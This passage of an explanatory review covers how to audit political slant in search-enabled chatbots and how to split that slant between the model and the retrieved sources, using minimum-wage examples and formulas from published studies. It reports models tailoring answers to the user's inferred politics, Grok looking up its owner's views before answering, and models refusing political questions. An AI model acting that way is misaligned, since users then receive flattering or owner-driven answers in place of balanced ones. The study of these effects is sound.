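# Separating a language model's own slant from slant it takes from retrieved sources

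## How a model with search produces an answer, and where slant can enter

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on these models and can also search the web before they answer. Their answers can therefore draw on both the web pages they retrieve and the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In pretraining, a developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts a very large collection of text well. In fine-tuning, which covers all later training, the developer adjusts them further so that the model follows instructions and writes the kind of answer that raters prefer. Whatever the model can produce from its weights alone is called its parametric memory.

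The other store lies outside the model. In retrieval, software fetches documents from the web or a private collection and places them in the model's input before it answers. The retriever, such as a search engine, selects and ranks documents from the corpus, which is the whole collection available to it. The context is everything in the input for one answer, including the user's question, any standing instructions and the retrieved documents.

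If someone asks a chatbot with search whether the United States should raise its minimum wage, the answer may favour one side. A reader cannot tell why from the answer alone. The model may have learned the slant in training, the search may have returned one-sided pages, or most published writing on the subject may lean that way. An auditor, meaning anyone who tests how the system behaves, has to tell these causes apart.

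### Slant, error and one-sided evidence

Slant is a systematic lean of answers towards one side, relative to a stated baseline. An occasional lopsided answer is not slant, and search-enabled models produce many of them. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) repeated questions that call for yes, no or neither, and up to 27% of the answers changed within five minutes. An auditor therefore needs many answers to distinguish slant from this variation.

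An answer can also be slanted without containing an error. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of search queries about a Congressional Budget Office report on a $10.10 federal minimum wage. One query mentions the estimate that the increase would lift nearly a million people out of poverty, and the other mentions the estimate that it would reduce employment by about 500,000 jobs. An answer that gives only one of these figures is accurate but one-sided. OpenAI calls this "asymmetric coverage" in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which lists it as one of five forms of political bias. The others are dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's charged language, stating political opinions as the model's own, and refusing political questions without good reason. OpenAI left web search out of that evaluation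 because retrieval and source selection are separate systems, so the roughly 30% fall in bias scores it reports for GPT-5 doesn't measure slant from retrieved documents.

Accurate reports of one-sided evidence are harder to classify. If the careful studies of a question mostly agree, an answer that gives two camps equal space misrepresents the evidence. Whether a lean counts as slant depends on the baseline, and several baselines are defensible. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, put neutral election questions to four search engines and two chatbots before the 2024 European and American elections. They compared the political mentions in the results with past votes, polls, news coverage and an equal share for every political family. In Europe, the search engines mentioned far-right parties and politicians more than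 any of these baselines would predict. The finding is stronger because it holds across baselines, but counting mentions does not distinguish a warning about a party from a recommendation of it.

The model's own slant is the slant its answers still show when the retrieved documents are balanced or absent, though these two conditions can give different results. Inherited slant is the part of an answer's slant that changes when the slant of the retrieved documents changes.

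### A left lean without a known cause

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models could judge more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Web search raised the macro F1 of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 0.26 to 0.76. Macro F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that rewards correct labels and weights all six ratings equally.

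The researchers then scored each site that the search-enabled GPT models cited, from −1 if only Democrats had shared it on Twitter to +1 if only Republicans had. Citations were most common at −0.3, which is PolitiFact's score, but they still leaned left when the researchers removed PolitiFact. The researchers could not tell whether the model, the search pipeline or the available information caused the lean. Reliable outlets may have more left-leaning audiences, in which case a search for reliable pages would produce the same pattern.

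The finding rests on only two OpenAI models, because the Gemini models almost never cited a page. It covers only citations, and DeVerna and colleagues did not test whether the verdicts favoured one party. The score measures who shares a site, which is a rough guide to what the site publishes. The task also affected which sites were cited, because PolitiFact had published an article on every claim and a search that worked well would find it. 46% of GPT-4o's answers linked to exactly the right article.

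A different baseline can even reverse the direction of the measured slant. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, asked three models for the latest news on 24 topics and compared the outlets with those in Google News. The outlets from GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaned to the right of that baseline, and those from Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly to the left. These results may still be consistent with the fact-checking study, which also included a search version of GPT-4o mini. The tasks and rating lists differed, and a set of outlets can be to the left of the midpoint between Democratic and Republican audiences but to the right of Google News.

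### One question through the pipeline

Before the minimum-wage question arrives, the model's context usually holds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that runs the chatbot or from a business that builds on its model (the deployer). Whoever writes these instructions can slant the answer, sometimes unintentionally. In *Grok*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2025) reproduced the system prompt of xAI's Grok 4. It included instructions to look for sources representing all parties on controversial questions and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The first instruction encourages balance, but the second could lead a model to discount a newspaper's account of the wage increase more heavily than a lobby group's.

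The user also affects the slant of an answer. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three sets of political survey questions to six leading models and varied only the asker's stated identity. All six models leaned left at baseline, but their scores shifted with the asker, so part of what looks like a fixed lean is the model adapting to whoever seems to be asking.

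The system then either searches or answers from what the model learned in training. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it draws on stable knowledge. The minimum wage falls in between, since the economic arguments are old and the bills before Congress are new. Products differ widely in how much they search. On the same queries, Kirsten and colleagues found that GPT-4o with optional search consulted less than one page on average, while Perplexity's Sonar consulted 14. If the system doesn't search, any slant in the answer comes from the weights and the instructions rather than from retrieved documents. The developer shapes this step through training, and a deployer can encourage or discourage searching through the system prompt.

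A company can also withhold the generated answer. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent 55,393 trending queries to Google. An AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, appeared for 13.7% of them, and the rate was markedly lower on politically sensitive topics.

If the system searches, the model turns the question into queries, and the wording of those queries affects which sources it retrieves. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search*, the user's location and saved memories may also shape the queries.

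Next, the retriever ranks documents. A one-sided corpus can slant the results, but Tang and colleagues found that results can lean even when the corpus is balanced. They assembled about 17,000 news articles, half from the left and half from the right, and wrote 3,723 pairs of queries. Both queries in a pair concerned the same story from the same angle, but one used left-leaning terms and the other right-leaning terms. All six retrievers, which were embedding models that match texts by meaning and one keyword method, returned articles that matched the lean of the query. For example, a query about lifting workers out of poverty would tend to return articles from different newspapers than a query about lost jobs. It is unclear whether commercial web search engines behave the same way.

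The AI company often has only partial control over how search results are ranked. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* states that ChatGPT may send queries to Microsoft's search engine Bing, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* mentions both outside search providers and material supplied directly by partner publishers. Slant in an outside engine's results may therefore reach the model's answers. In the American part of their study, Damião and colleagues found that the mix of political issues in answers from Microsoft's Copilot, which had live web access, closely resembled Bing's. This is consistent with Copilot inheriting the mix from Bing, but the comparison rests on only 77 answers from Copilot and ChatGPT combined.

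Publishers also have some control over which pages a model can find. To appear in ChatGPT search, a site has to allow OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects pages. Grossman (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found that AI Overviews are significantly less likely to retrieve sites that block Google's AI crawler. If outlets on one side of politics blocked crawlers more than outlets on the other, the pages available to the model would shift toward the side that blocked less, even if nobody at the AI company or the search engine intended it.

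An auditor can't reliably find out which sources a model retrieved by typing the same question into an ordinary search engine. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains that AI Overviews cited were absent from the first page of results for the same query. Kirsten and colleagues found that, on average, 27% of the domains behind an AI Overview were missing even from Google's top hundred results.

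A page that the search returns may not reach the model's context in full. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can write and run code that first filters the results to keep only what is relevant. A filter that kept an article's paragraphs on employment and dropped those on poverty would make a balanced article one-sided. The developer shapes the filtering, and the deployer can restrict searches to approved domains or block specific ones. Outsiders see little of this, since Anthropic's interface returns each page's address, title and age in readable form but encrypts its content.

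Finally, the model writes the answer, drawing on both its parametric memory and the retrieved documents. Its weights affect which estimate comes first, how much space each side gets and which study it describes sceptically. They can also supply claims that no document contains. Xu and colleagues broke AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and checked them against the cited pages. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the text that the researchers could retrieve did not address a further 7.0%. Some of that 7.0% may have come from parametric memory, and some from parts of pages that the researchers' software missed.

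An answer's citations are an incomplete record of what went into it. In the fact-checking study, 36% of the answers from GPT-4o with search and no curated material contained no link. A page can affect an answer without being cited, and the model may also cite pages that had no effect on the answer.

### Why the cause matters

Suppose eight of the ten pages in the context favour a higher minimum wage, and the model summarises them faithfully. The slant in the answer comes from the pages, and retraining the model to be even-handed would not change them. The developer could train the model to lean the other way to compensate, but its answers would then be slanted whenever it ran without search or the index changed. Now suppose five pages favour an increase and five oppose it, but the model discounts most of what the opponents have written. A better index would do little, because the context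 already contains good pages from both sides.

DeVerna and colleagues provide some evidence of how much documents alone can change a model's answers. When they gave GPT-4o, without web search, six summaries of PolitiFact articles for each claim, its score rose from 0.26 to 0.90 with no retraining. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the model mostly had to pick the right summary and copy the label. It would presumably have copied verdicts from a partisan source about as readily. Good documents also don't guarantee a faithful answer. Xu and colleagues found that in AI Overviews, the credibility of the sources was largely independent of how well the claims were supported. Their result concerns accuracy, but slant may well behave similarly, so a model could give a slanted summary of balanced sources.

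Tang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the biases in a system's corpus, retriever and model do not simply add up to its total bias. Fixing one component can therefore change the total by more or less than that component's own bias.

### Influence, origin and responsibility

People arguing over a slanted answer tend to treat three questions as one: what influenced the answer, where the slant originated, and who should fix it. The Grok 4 episode in July 2025 shows that these questions can have very different answers.

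Willison asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and told it to answer in one word. Grok searched the social network X for posts on the subject by Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and answered "Israel". Musk's posts were in the context and are the obvious possible influence, but we can't tell from the search log whether they changed the answer, since the model might have given the same one without them. In another user's run, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

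Nothing in the system prompt mentioned Musk, and his posts came up because the model searched for them by name, not because X's index promoted them. Willison's best guess was that the model associated itself with xAI, and xAI with Musk, and so looked up his views when asked for its own. xAI later gave much the same explanation. If that is right, the slanted material came from retrieval, but the tendency to fetch it came from the model.

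xAI acted on the prompt first. It added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. A second post, by Willison (2025), records another new line, which tells the model to avoid searching when a question concerns its own identity or preferences. As The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported, the company also said that "a fix to the underlying model" was in the works. A prompt is quick to change, but it leaves the weights as they were, and a business that runs the same model under its own prompt may see the old behaviour return.

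In the Grok case, one company controlled the model, the prompt and the social network, so there was little doubt about who could act. This is less clear for the left-leaning citations in the fact-checking study. If they arose because the outlets that check political claims mostly have left-leaning audiences, OpenAI did not create the lean, and retraining GPT-4o would not remove its source. OpenAI could still decide how to rank and present those outlets. Measuring influence or origin cannot settle whether it should counteract a lean it did not create, because that depends on the baseline one accepts and on what the company owes its users, including any legal duties.

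## Measuring slant and dividing it between model and sources

To divide an answer's slant between a model and its sources, an auditor has to measure both on the same scale. Most studies ask questions that have two defensible answers, one from each side of a dispute, and count how often the system chooses each side. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved documents. One of its questions asks how changing the minimum wage affects workers and businesses. The model has to choose between a statement that an increase will improve low-income workers' living standards and a statement that it will lead to job losses and hinder small businesses.

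Each conservative choice counts as +1 and each liberal choice as −1. The slant score is the average:

slant score = (conservative choices − liberal choices) ÷ number of questions

A system that always chooses the liberal statement scores −1, and one that chooses each side equally often scores 0. A score of −0.85 means about 92.5% of the choices were liberal. The same formula works for a set of documents once a judge has labelled each one. A document that supports both sides, or neither, counts as 0.

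### Judges, refusals and the zero point

Multiple-choice answers are easy to count, but a model may favour whichever option comes first, so Kim and colleagues shuffled the order. Agree-or-disagree questions have a similar weakness, because language models tend to agree. A test can offset this by using statements from both sides and reversing the scores for one side, as *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) did in part of the study.

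Measuring slant in documents and free-text answers requires a judge, and human judges often disagree. Kim and colleagues had three people sort a small set of political documents into left, centre and right, and any two of them agreed 64% of the time on average. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers then used as their judge, agreed with the people 60% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with them 38% of the time, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing. A good model can therefore be about as reliable as another person, but neither can reliably label a single document.

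Random mistakes by a judge pull an average score towards zero, but a judge with a slant of its own shifts every score in one direction, which is harder to notice. An auditor can reduce this risk by using judges from different companies and not telling them which condition produced each answer.

Refusals can even reverse the apparent direction of a change. In *ReFaRAG*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues put 200 political questions of the same kind to four models and counted each refusal as 0. Without documents, Mistral 7B refused 73.5% of the questions and scored −0.22. With one retrieved document per question, it refused 0.5% and scored −0.355, so retrieval appears to have moved it to the left. But on the questions it answered, its score went from about −0.83 without documents to about −0.36 with them, a large move towards the centre.

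The questions that Mistral answered without documents may not have been typical. But Kim and colleagues got a similar score for the same model, −0.81, by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two options, so −0.83 is probably closer to the truth than −0.22. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026), Mistral refused all 220 questions about gender that it was asked without documents, and so scored 0, the same as a perfectly balanced model. An auditor should therefore report the refusal rate and the score among answered questions alongside the overall score.

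The zero point is also a choice. In these tests, zero means the system picks each side equally often. That is reasonable only because the researchers wrote questions for which both options are plausible, and Zhao and colleagues warn that an even split isn't a requirement for every question. The choice of zero affects how much slant an auditor attributes to the model, but not how far the answers move when the documents change.

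### Conditions that change the score

The same model can look left-wing on one political test and centrist on another. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss service that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The models generally agreed most with left-wing parties. Barmettler then asked leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums after reading a summary from the government's official booklet. The eight models compared on both tests agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but agreed more with Die Mitte on the referendums, by 22 points.

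Part of that gap may come from the answer format, because the questionnaire offered four options and the referendums offered only yes or no. Some models may also have learned the results of older votes during pretraining, since GPT-5.4 matched the popular outcome 98% of the time. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its position on the referendums, although eight models are too few to rule out a link.

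xAI's Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 referendum proposals, at nearly the same rate for progressive and conservative ones, so it would look conservative on a test made up mostly of progressive proposals. GPT-5.4 voted consistently across Switzerland's four national languages on 98% of the proposals, but Mistral's model did so on only 50%. An auditor comparing answers with and without retrieval needs to use the same questions, answer format, background information and language for both. Otherwise, any difference between the answers may come from the test.

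Even single words can change which side a model takes. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested ten models on ten disputed topics, changing only politically charged terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The seven models with publicly available weights switched sides in 16.9% of the matched pairs, and the three closed models in 4.2%. Tang and colleagues found that politically worded queries also retrieve more articles from the matching side, so when search is on, wording can affect the answer both directly and through the sources. To isolate how a model uses its documents, an auditor has to keep both the question and the documents fixed.

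What the model infers about the asker has a larger effect. On 500 survey questions that strongly divide Americans by party, the six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested gave answers closer to Democrats' 70–77% of the time. This fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

One explanation is that a bare survey question already suggests a left-leaning asker. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the responses named a researcher, pollster or academic. In 75% of cases, the models predicted that this person wanted the answer Democrats prefer. A model's account of its own behaviour may be wrong, but the shifts in the answers are real whatever caused them. Because a model may assume an asker when none is specified, it is safer for an auditor to state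 the same identity in every condition and then repeat the test with several identities.

Real users supply such cues without stating them, because chatbots can remember earlier conversations. To test the effect, the Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) at Princeton University recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races in the days before the November 2026 US midterm elections. A browser extension sent election questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Judges from Anthropic and OpenAI then rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which were personalised.

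Answers vary from run to run, so the test for an effect of personalisation is whether a personalised and an unpersonalised answer differ by more than two unpersonalised ones do. According to CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), they did, by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. These effects are small and preliminary, and ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

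CITP found no substantial differences in the sources or tone of the answers. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, which suggests that personalisation mostly affected the writing and not the search. Auditors of retrieval therefore need to keep the same account and memory settings throughout. Switching memory off doesn't remove every cue, since the model often still receives the user's name and approximate location. Using the developer interface avoids these cues but leaves out the consumer product's instructions and tools, so the results may not match what users see.

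### An equation for the effect of retrieved documents

With the test conditions fixed, the auditor can vary the documents. Kim and colleagues describe the result with one equation:

R = sE + L + e

R is the slant of the system's answers when the model has a retrieved document. E is the slant of the retrieved documents, and L is the slant of the model's answers with no document. The sensitivity s is how far R moves for each unit of change in E. If s is 0, the documents' slant has no effect on the answers, and if s is 1, the answers shift as far as the documents do. The remainder e covers anything else that affects R, such as a document's quality or relevance.

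The equation has no separate term for the corpus because Kim and colleagues measure E from the documents that reach the model. It therefore separates the model's slant from the slant of the documents it received, but does not explain why it received those documents.

The researchers needed retrievers with many slants to estimate s. They started with GTE-base, an embedding model with 109 million weights, and trained it to rank conservative documents above liberal ones. For a separate test on gender, they trained it to rank documents about women above documents about men. They varied the strength of the training to produce 60 retrievers for each task, then picked 20 that covered the full range of slants.

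They connected each of these retrievers to six language models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, two of Google's Gemma 2, and Mistral 7B. The retriever supplied one document per question. For the 200 questions in the political test, it drew on a corpus of social media posts, news articles and congressional newsletters. For the gender test, it drew on Wikipedia. That test had 145 questions that ask for the name of a person, such as a famous athlete. Each of these questions had correct answers of both genders, so a model could favour men without making a factual error.

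Without documents, all six models favoured men, and all except the larger Gemma leaned liberal. With documents, R rose roughly linearly with E for every model. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different embedding model and different corpora.

The line makes it possible to remove the slant by biasing the retriever in the opposite direction. To reach zero slant in the gender test, all six models needed a retriever that favoured women rather than a neutral one. In the political test, five needed one that favoured conservative documents. These retrievers were still nearly as good at finding relevant documents. On a standard 0-to-1 measure of whether the top result is relevant, the worst of them scored 0.481, compared with 0.526 for the original. Adding randomness to the original retriever's choice did not help, because most of its top eight documents leaned the same way.

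### The numbers for Llama 3.1 8B

The equation is useful for estimating which mix of documents would bring a system's slant to zero. In the political test, Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the three Llama models, had a slant of L = −0.85 without documents. With the original retriever's documents, whose slant was E = −0.43, the system's slant was R = −0.50. The line that Kim and colleagues fitted for this model reaches R = 0 at E = 0.40, or about 70% conservative and 30% liberal documents.

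Between those two points, R rises by 0.50 while E rises by 0.83, so the slope is 0.50 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.60. Moving from E = −0.43 to balanced documents at E = 0 would raise R by 0.60 × 0.43, or 0.26, to about −0.24.

The table below repeats this calculation for all six models. The first three columns of numbers are published figures from Kim and colleagues, and the other three are calculated from them. The original retriever has E = −0.43 in every row.

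| Model | L (no document) | R (original retriever) | E at which R = 0 | Slope s | R with balanced documents | Remainder e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.61 |
| Llama 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.10 | 0.79 |
| Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.00 | −0.04 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.29 | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
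| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | −0.29 | 0.52 |

Each model's slope is estimated from two points rather than fitted to all 20 retrievers, and the estimate assumes that the original retriever lies on the line. The order of the slopes agrees with Kim and colleagues' description, in which Llama 405B is more sensitive than Llama 8B and the Gemma models are the least sensitive. The slope for Gemma 27B is the least certain, because rounding in R alone could put it between 0.07 and 0.12. The researchers released their data and code, so an auditor can fit exact slopes.

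For Llama 8B, the documents leaned left (−0.43), and the positive slope (0.60) means that their lean pulled the answers left. The inherited slant, measured against balanced documents, is therefore 0.60 × −0.43, or −0.26. Subtracting L from R doesn't isolate this effect. The difference is +0.35, which suggests that the documents pushed the answers to the right, but it combines the inherited slant with a remainder of +0.61.

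So R − L is the sum of two opposing effects. Something about going from no document to one moved the answers 0.61 to the right, and the documents' own slant moved them 0.26 back to the left. *ReFaRAG* shows the same pattern for Llama 8B with different questions. The model's slant was −0.74 without documents and −0.33 with documents that leaned slightly left (−0.17).

### Why an auditor needs placebo documents

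Kim and colleagues call e a noise term, but for the three Llama models and Mistral it lies between 0.52 and 0.79. Random error would not be so large or always have the same sign, so something systematic must have changed when the researchers added a document.

One candidate is the instruction. The political prompt tells the model to choose the best answer, and adds "based on the CONTEXT" when a document is supplied. R and L therefore come from different tasks. A model might report its preferred view when it has no document and try to summarise the document when it has one.

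The gender test offers a partial check, because its instruction stayed the same and only the document was new. The same arithmetic gives remainders of 0.15 to 0.29, which are smaller than those for Llama and Mistral in the political test but not zero. This is consistent with the instruction accounting for part of the political remainder, but doesn't prove it, because the two tests also differ in subject, corpus and answer format.

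A document may also make a model more willing to answer. Gemma 9B refused 85.5% of the political questions in *ReFaRAG* without a document and 8% with one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model may treat the document as a sign of the user's views and answer in agreement with them, or that the document may weaken the caution the model learned in fine-tuning. In either case, the model answers a different set of questions, which may change its slant score.

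To separate these effects, an auditor can use placebo documents, which look like search results but are irrelevant to the disputed point. For the minimum-wage question, a placebo could be an article about the history of a government building, matched to the real documents in length and layout and given with the same instruction. The difference between the placebo and no-document conditions measures the effect of having any document. The difference between slanted and balanced documents, with everything else fixed, measures the inherited slant.

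An irrelevant placebo page may look like a failed search, and the model may then rely on its parametric memory more than it would with a useful page. Balanced documents on the disputed point avoid this problem, but their arguments can change the answer. An auditor can run both to see how much the result depends on which one is used. The search-off test, which compares answers with retrieval on and off, cannot separate these effects on its own.

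### Sensitivity is a property of the model

The inherited slant, sE, depends on both the the sources and the model. E measures how one-sided the documents are, and the slope s measures how closely the model follows them, so halving either would halve the inherited slant. In the political test, slopes range from about 0.10 to 1.00 across the six models. All six answered the same questions with documents from the same retrievers, so the difference must come from the models.

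Without documents, Llama 405B leaned left almost as much as Llama 8B, at −0.81 against −0.85. With balanced documents, its slant would be about −0.04, much smaller than Llama 8B's −0.24. But one-sided documents would also move Llama 405B further, because its slope is about 1. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following instructions, including an instruction to rely on the context.

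A strong slant of its own doesn't make a model resistant to documents. Mistral leaned heavily left without documents and still had a higher slope than either Gemma model. Gemma's scores without documents, though, may reflect refusals more than political balance. In *ReFaRAG*, Gemma 9B scored −0.145, exactly what a model would score if it refused 85.5% of the questions and chose the liberal option whenever it answered. The similar figure of −0.14 from Kim and colleagues could also reflect refusals if they did not rescale the probabilities of the two options to add up to 1.

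Sensitivity also depends on the subject. Llama 8B's slope, calculated from two points as before, is about 0.98 in the gender test and 0.60 in the political one. Across the six models, the gender slopes range from 0.83 to 1.12. Kim and colleagues think sensitivity differs by subject because developers have trained models to avoid gender stereotypes about pronouns and occupations but not to balance the names of public figures. An auditor therefore can't measure s on one topic and apply it to another. Sensitivity may also change with the prompt, and a deployer who adds "rely only on the search results" could raise it without changing the model or the documents.

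Low sensitivity (s) limits how much a different retriever can change the slant. The slant reaches zero when E equals −(L + e) ÷ s, but E must lie between −1 and +1. Kim and colleagues found that no retriever could remove the political slant of Qwen 2 7B, because the model leaned strongly to one side and its answers barely changed with the documents. Low sensitivity may protect against one-sided sources, but a model with s = 0 would also give the same answer when a balanced set of documents should have changed it.

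### When a straight line fails

Some of the straight lines in this research follow from how the experiments work. Zhao and colleagues did not train retrievers for *ReFaRAG*. For each question they found one liberal and one conservative document, and a random draw decided which one the model received. Let R₋ be the system's score if every question gets its liberal document, and R₊ the score if every question gets its conservative one. If a share m of the questions gets conservative documents, the expected score is:

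R = mR₊ + (1 − m)R₋

This is a straight line in m for any model, however it handles each document, so the line in *ReFaRAG* is weak evidence about how models behave. Because the relationship is linear, auditors need only two runs to calculate the slope, (R₊ − R₋) ÷ 2, and the score for an even mix, (R₊ + R₋) ÷ 2. In an even mix, half the questions get a liberal document and half get a conservative one. A single document that presents both sides would also give m = 0, but the model might respond to it quite differently.

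The linear relationships in Kim and colleagues' study are better evidence, because each retriever could return documents that differed in quality and relevance. They built small corpora with equal numbers of documents from each side, then varied the mix. With the original retriever and with one tuned to remove the slant, Llama 405B's answers changed in proportion to the slant of the corpus. With a retriever they had trained much too heavily towards one side, the relationship was not linear.

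Errors in judging the documents can also distort the slope. In the political test, Kim and colleagues knew which side each answer option belonged to, but they used a model to judge the documents' slant. If random mistakes make the documents look less slanted than they are, the measured range of E shrinks and the slope comes out too steep. This may be one reason some of the gender slopes exceed 1.

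Commercial systems usually give the model several documents, which can affect one another. In their 2026 study, Zhao and colleagues extended the equation by giving each position in the list its own slant and its own weight:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + L + e

They tested lists of two, three and five documents with four small models, and used the equation to predict the slant for combinations they had not used to fit it. This is a harder test than the one-document case, because the equation fails if the effect of one document depends on the others. By their count, it predicted well in 17 of 24 settings. In the political tests it explained between 90% and 99% of the variation in R. It did worst for Gemma with five documents on gender, explaining only 40%, possibly because Gemma refused so many of those questions.

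In the political tests, Llama and Gemma gave the first documents the most weight, while Qwen 2.5 7B weighted positions more evenly. An auditor who only counts left- and right-leaning pages would miss the effect of order, because swapping the first page with the fifth can change the answer without changing the count. Each position also mattered less in longer lists. A few weights in the gender tests were even negative, so a document about a woman in that position made the model choose men slightly more often. Zhao and colleagues suggest that redundant or conflicting documents may cause this. If so, a fixed weight for each position is only an approximation.

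### Sharing out an interaction

When the effect of one cause depends on another, the two interact, and there is no single correct way to divide the result between them. The figures for the two Llama models show the problem. Suppose a company runs Llama 8B with the original, left-leaning documents and considers switching to Llama 405B and to balanced documents. The arithmetic above gives a score for each combination:

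| | Left-leaning documents (E = −0.43) | Balanced documents (E = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.50 | −0.24 |
| Llama 405B | −0.47 | −0.04 |

Making both changes moves the score from −0.50 to −0.04, a total of 0.46. If the company changes the documents first, they account for 0.26 and the model for 0.20. If it changes the model first, the model accounts for only 0.03 and the documents for 0.43. The order matters because the larger model's score depends more on how slanted the documents are.

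An analyst could put more of the blame on the model by choosing the first order, or on the documents by choosing the second. In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to avoid this choice when dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. His method averages each member's contribution over every possible order. Here the documents get (0.26 + 0.43) ÷ 2, or about 0.35, and the model gets (0.20 + 0.03) ÷ 2, or about 0.12. Before rounding, the two shares add up to 0.46.

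The method can also cover more causes, such as the system prompt or the wording of the search queries, but the work grows quickly because three causes have 6 possible orders and five have 120. Researchers also use the same averaging to score individual documents within one answer.

Shapley's average treats every cause alike, so it is a reasonable way to describe how a slant arose. It is less useful for predicting the effect of a particular fix. If the company keeps Llama 8B and can change only the documents, it should expect an improvement of 0.26, not 0.35.

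## Comparing answers with search on and off

If a model's answers are just as slanted with search off, the model can produce the slant without retrieved pages. If the slant disappears, something about searching produced it, though not necessarily the slant of the pages. Llama 8B, for example, moved to the right when given left-leaning documents. An auditor therefore needs more than these two conditions to interpret the result.

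### Four conditions

The auditor first fixes everything except the documents: the exact version of the model, the system prompt, the questions and the instruction on how to use documents. That instruction should stay in the prompt even when there are no documents. It could read "Answer from what you know and from any documents below." The auditor then asks every question in four conditions:

- **Search off:** the model has no search tool and receives no documents.
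- **Placebo documents:** the model receives irrelevant pages in place of search results.
- **Saved documents:** the auditor runs the searches once, saves the pages and gives the model the same pages every time.
- **Live search:** the model searches for itself, as it does for ordinary users.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Placebo minus search off | The effect of having any documents, including a greater willingness to answer |
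| Saved minus placebo | The effect of what the documents contain, both their information and their slant |
| Live minus saved | The effect of the live search process: whether the model searches, which queries it writes and how the results change |
| Live minus search off | The total effect of search on the answers |

The total is the sum of the other three differences, which can cancel out. Suppose a model's slant on minimum-wage questions is −0.30 with search off, −0.10 with placebo documents, −0.35 with saved documents and −0.30 with live search. Having documents moved the answers 0.20 to the right, the contents of the saved pages moved them 0.25 to the left, and live search moved them 0.05 to the right. A test that compared only search off with live search would find no effect of search.

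Saved documents are useful because live search results change from one run to the next. With the pages fixed, any variation between repeated answers comes from the model, and the auditor can give the same pages to a new version months later. But the saved pages are pasted in as text, and the model may treat them differently from results that arrive through its search tool. The difference between answers based on live and saved documents includes any such effect.

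The four conditions should run over the same hours, in random order, because both models and the news change. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) queried 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024 to track the effects of model updates and campaign events. An update may affect only some users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version still adapted its answers on abortion to conservative users, but no longer to liberal ones.

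Each question also needs several answers with search on and several with search off. Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, measured social bias in Meta's Llama 3 8B with and without retrieval. They report that retrieved context reduced bias and step-by-step reasoning increased it. But they ran each experiment only once, which makes it harder to tell a small effect from ordinary variation between runs.

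### Voting advice in Japan

For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked AI models which party a voter should choose on Japan's proportional ballot, where people vote for a party rather than a candidate. They did this in the final week of the campaign for the snap lower house election on February 8, 2026.

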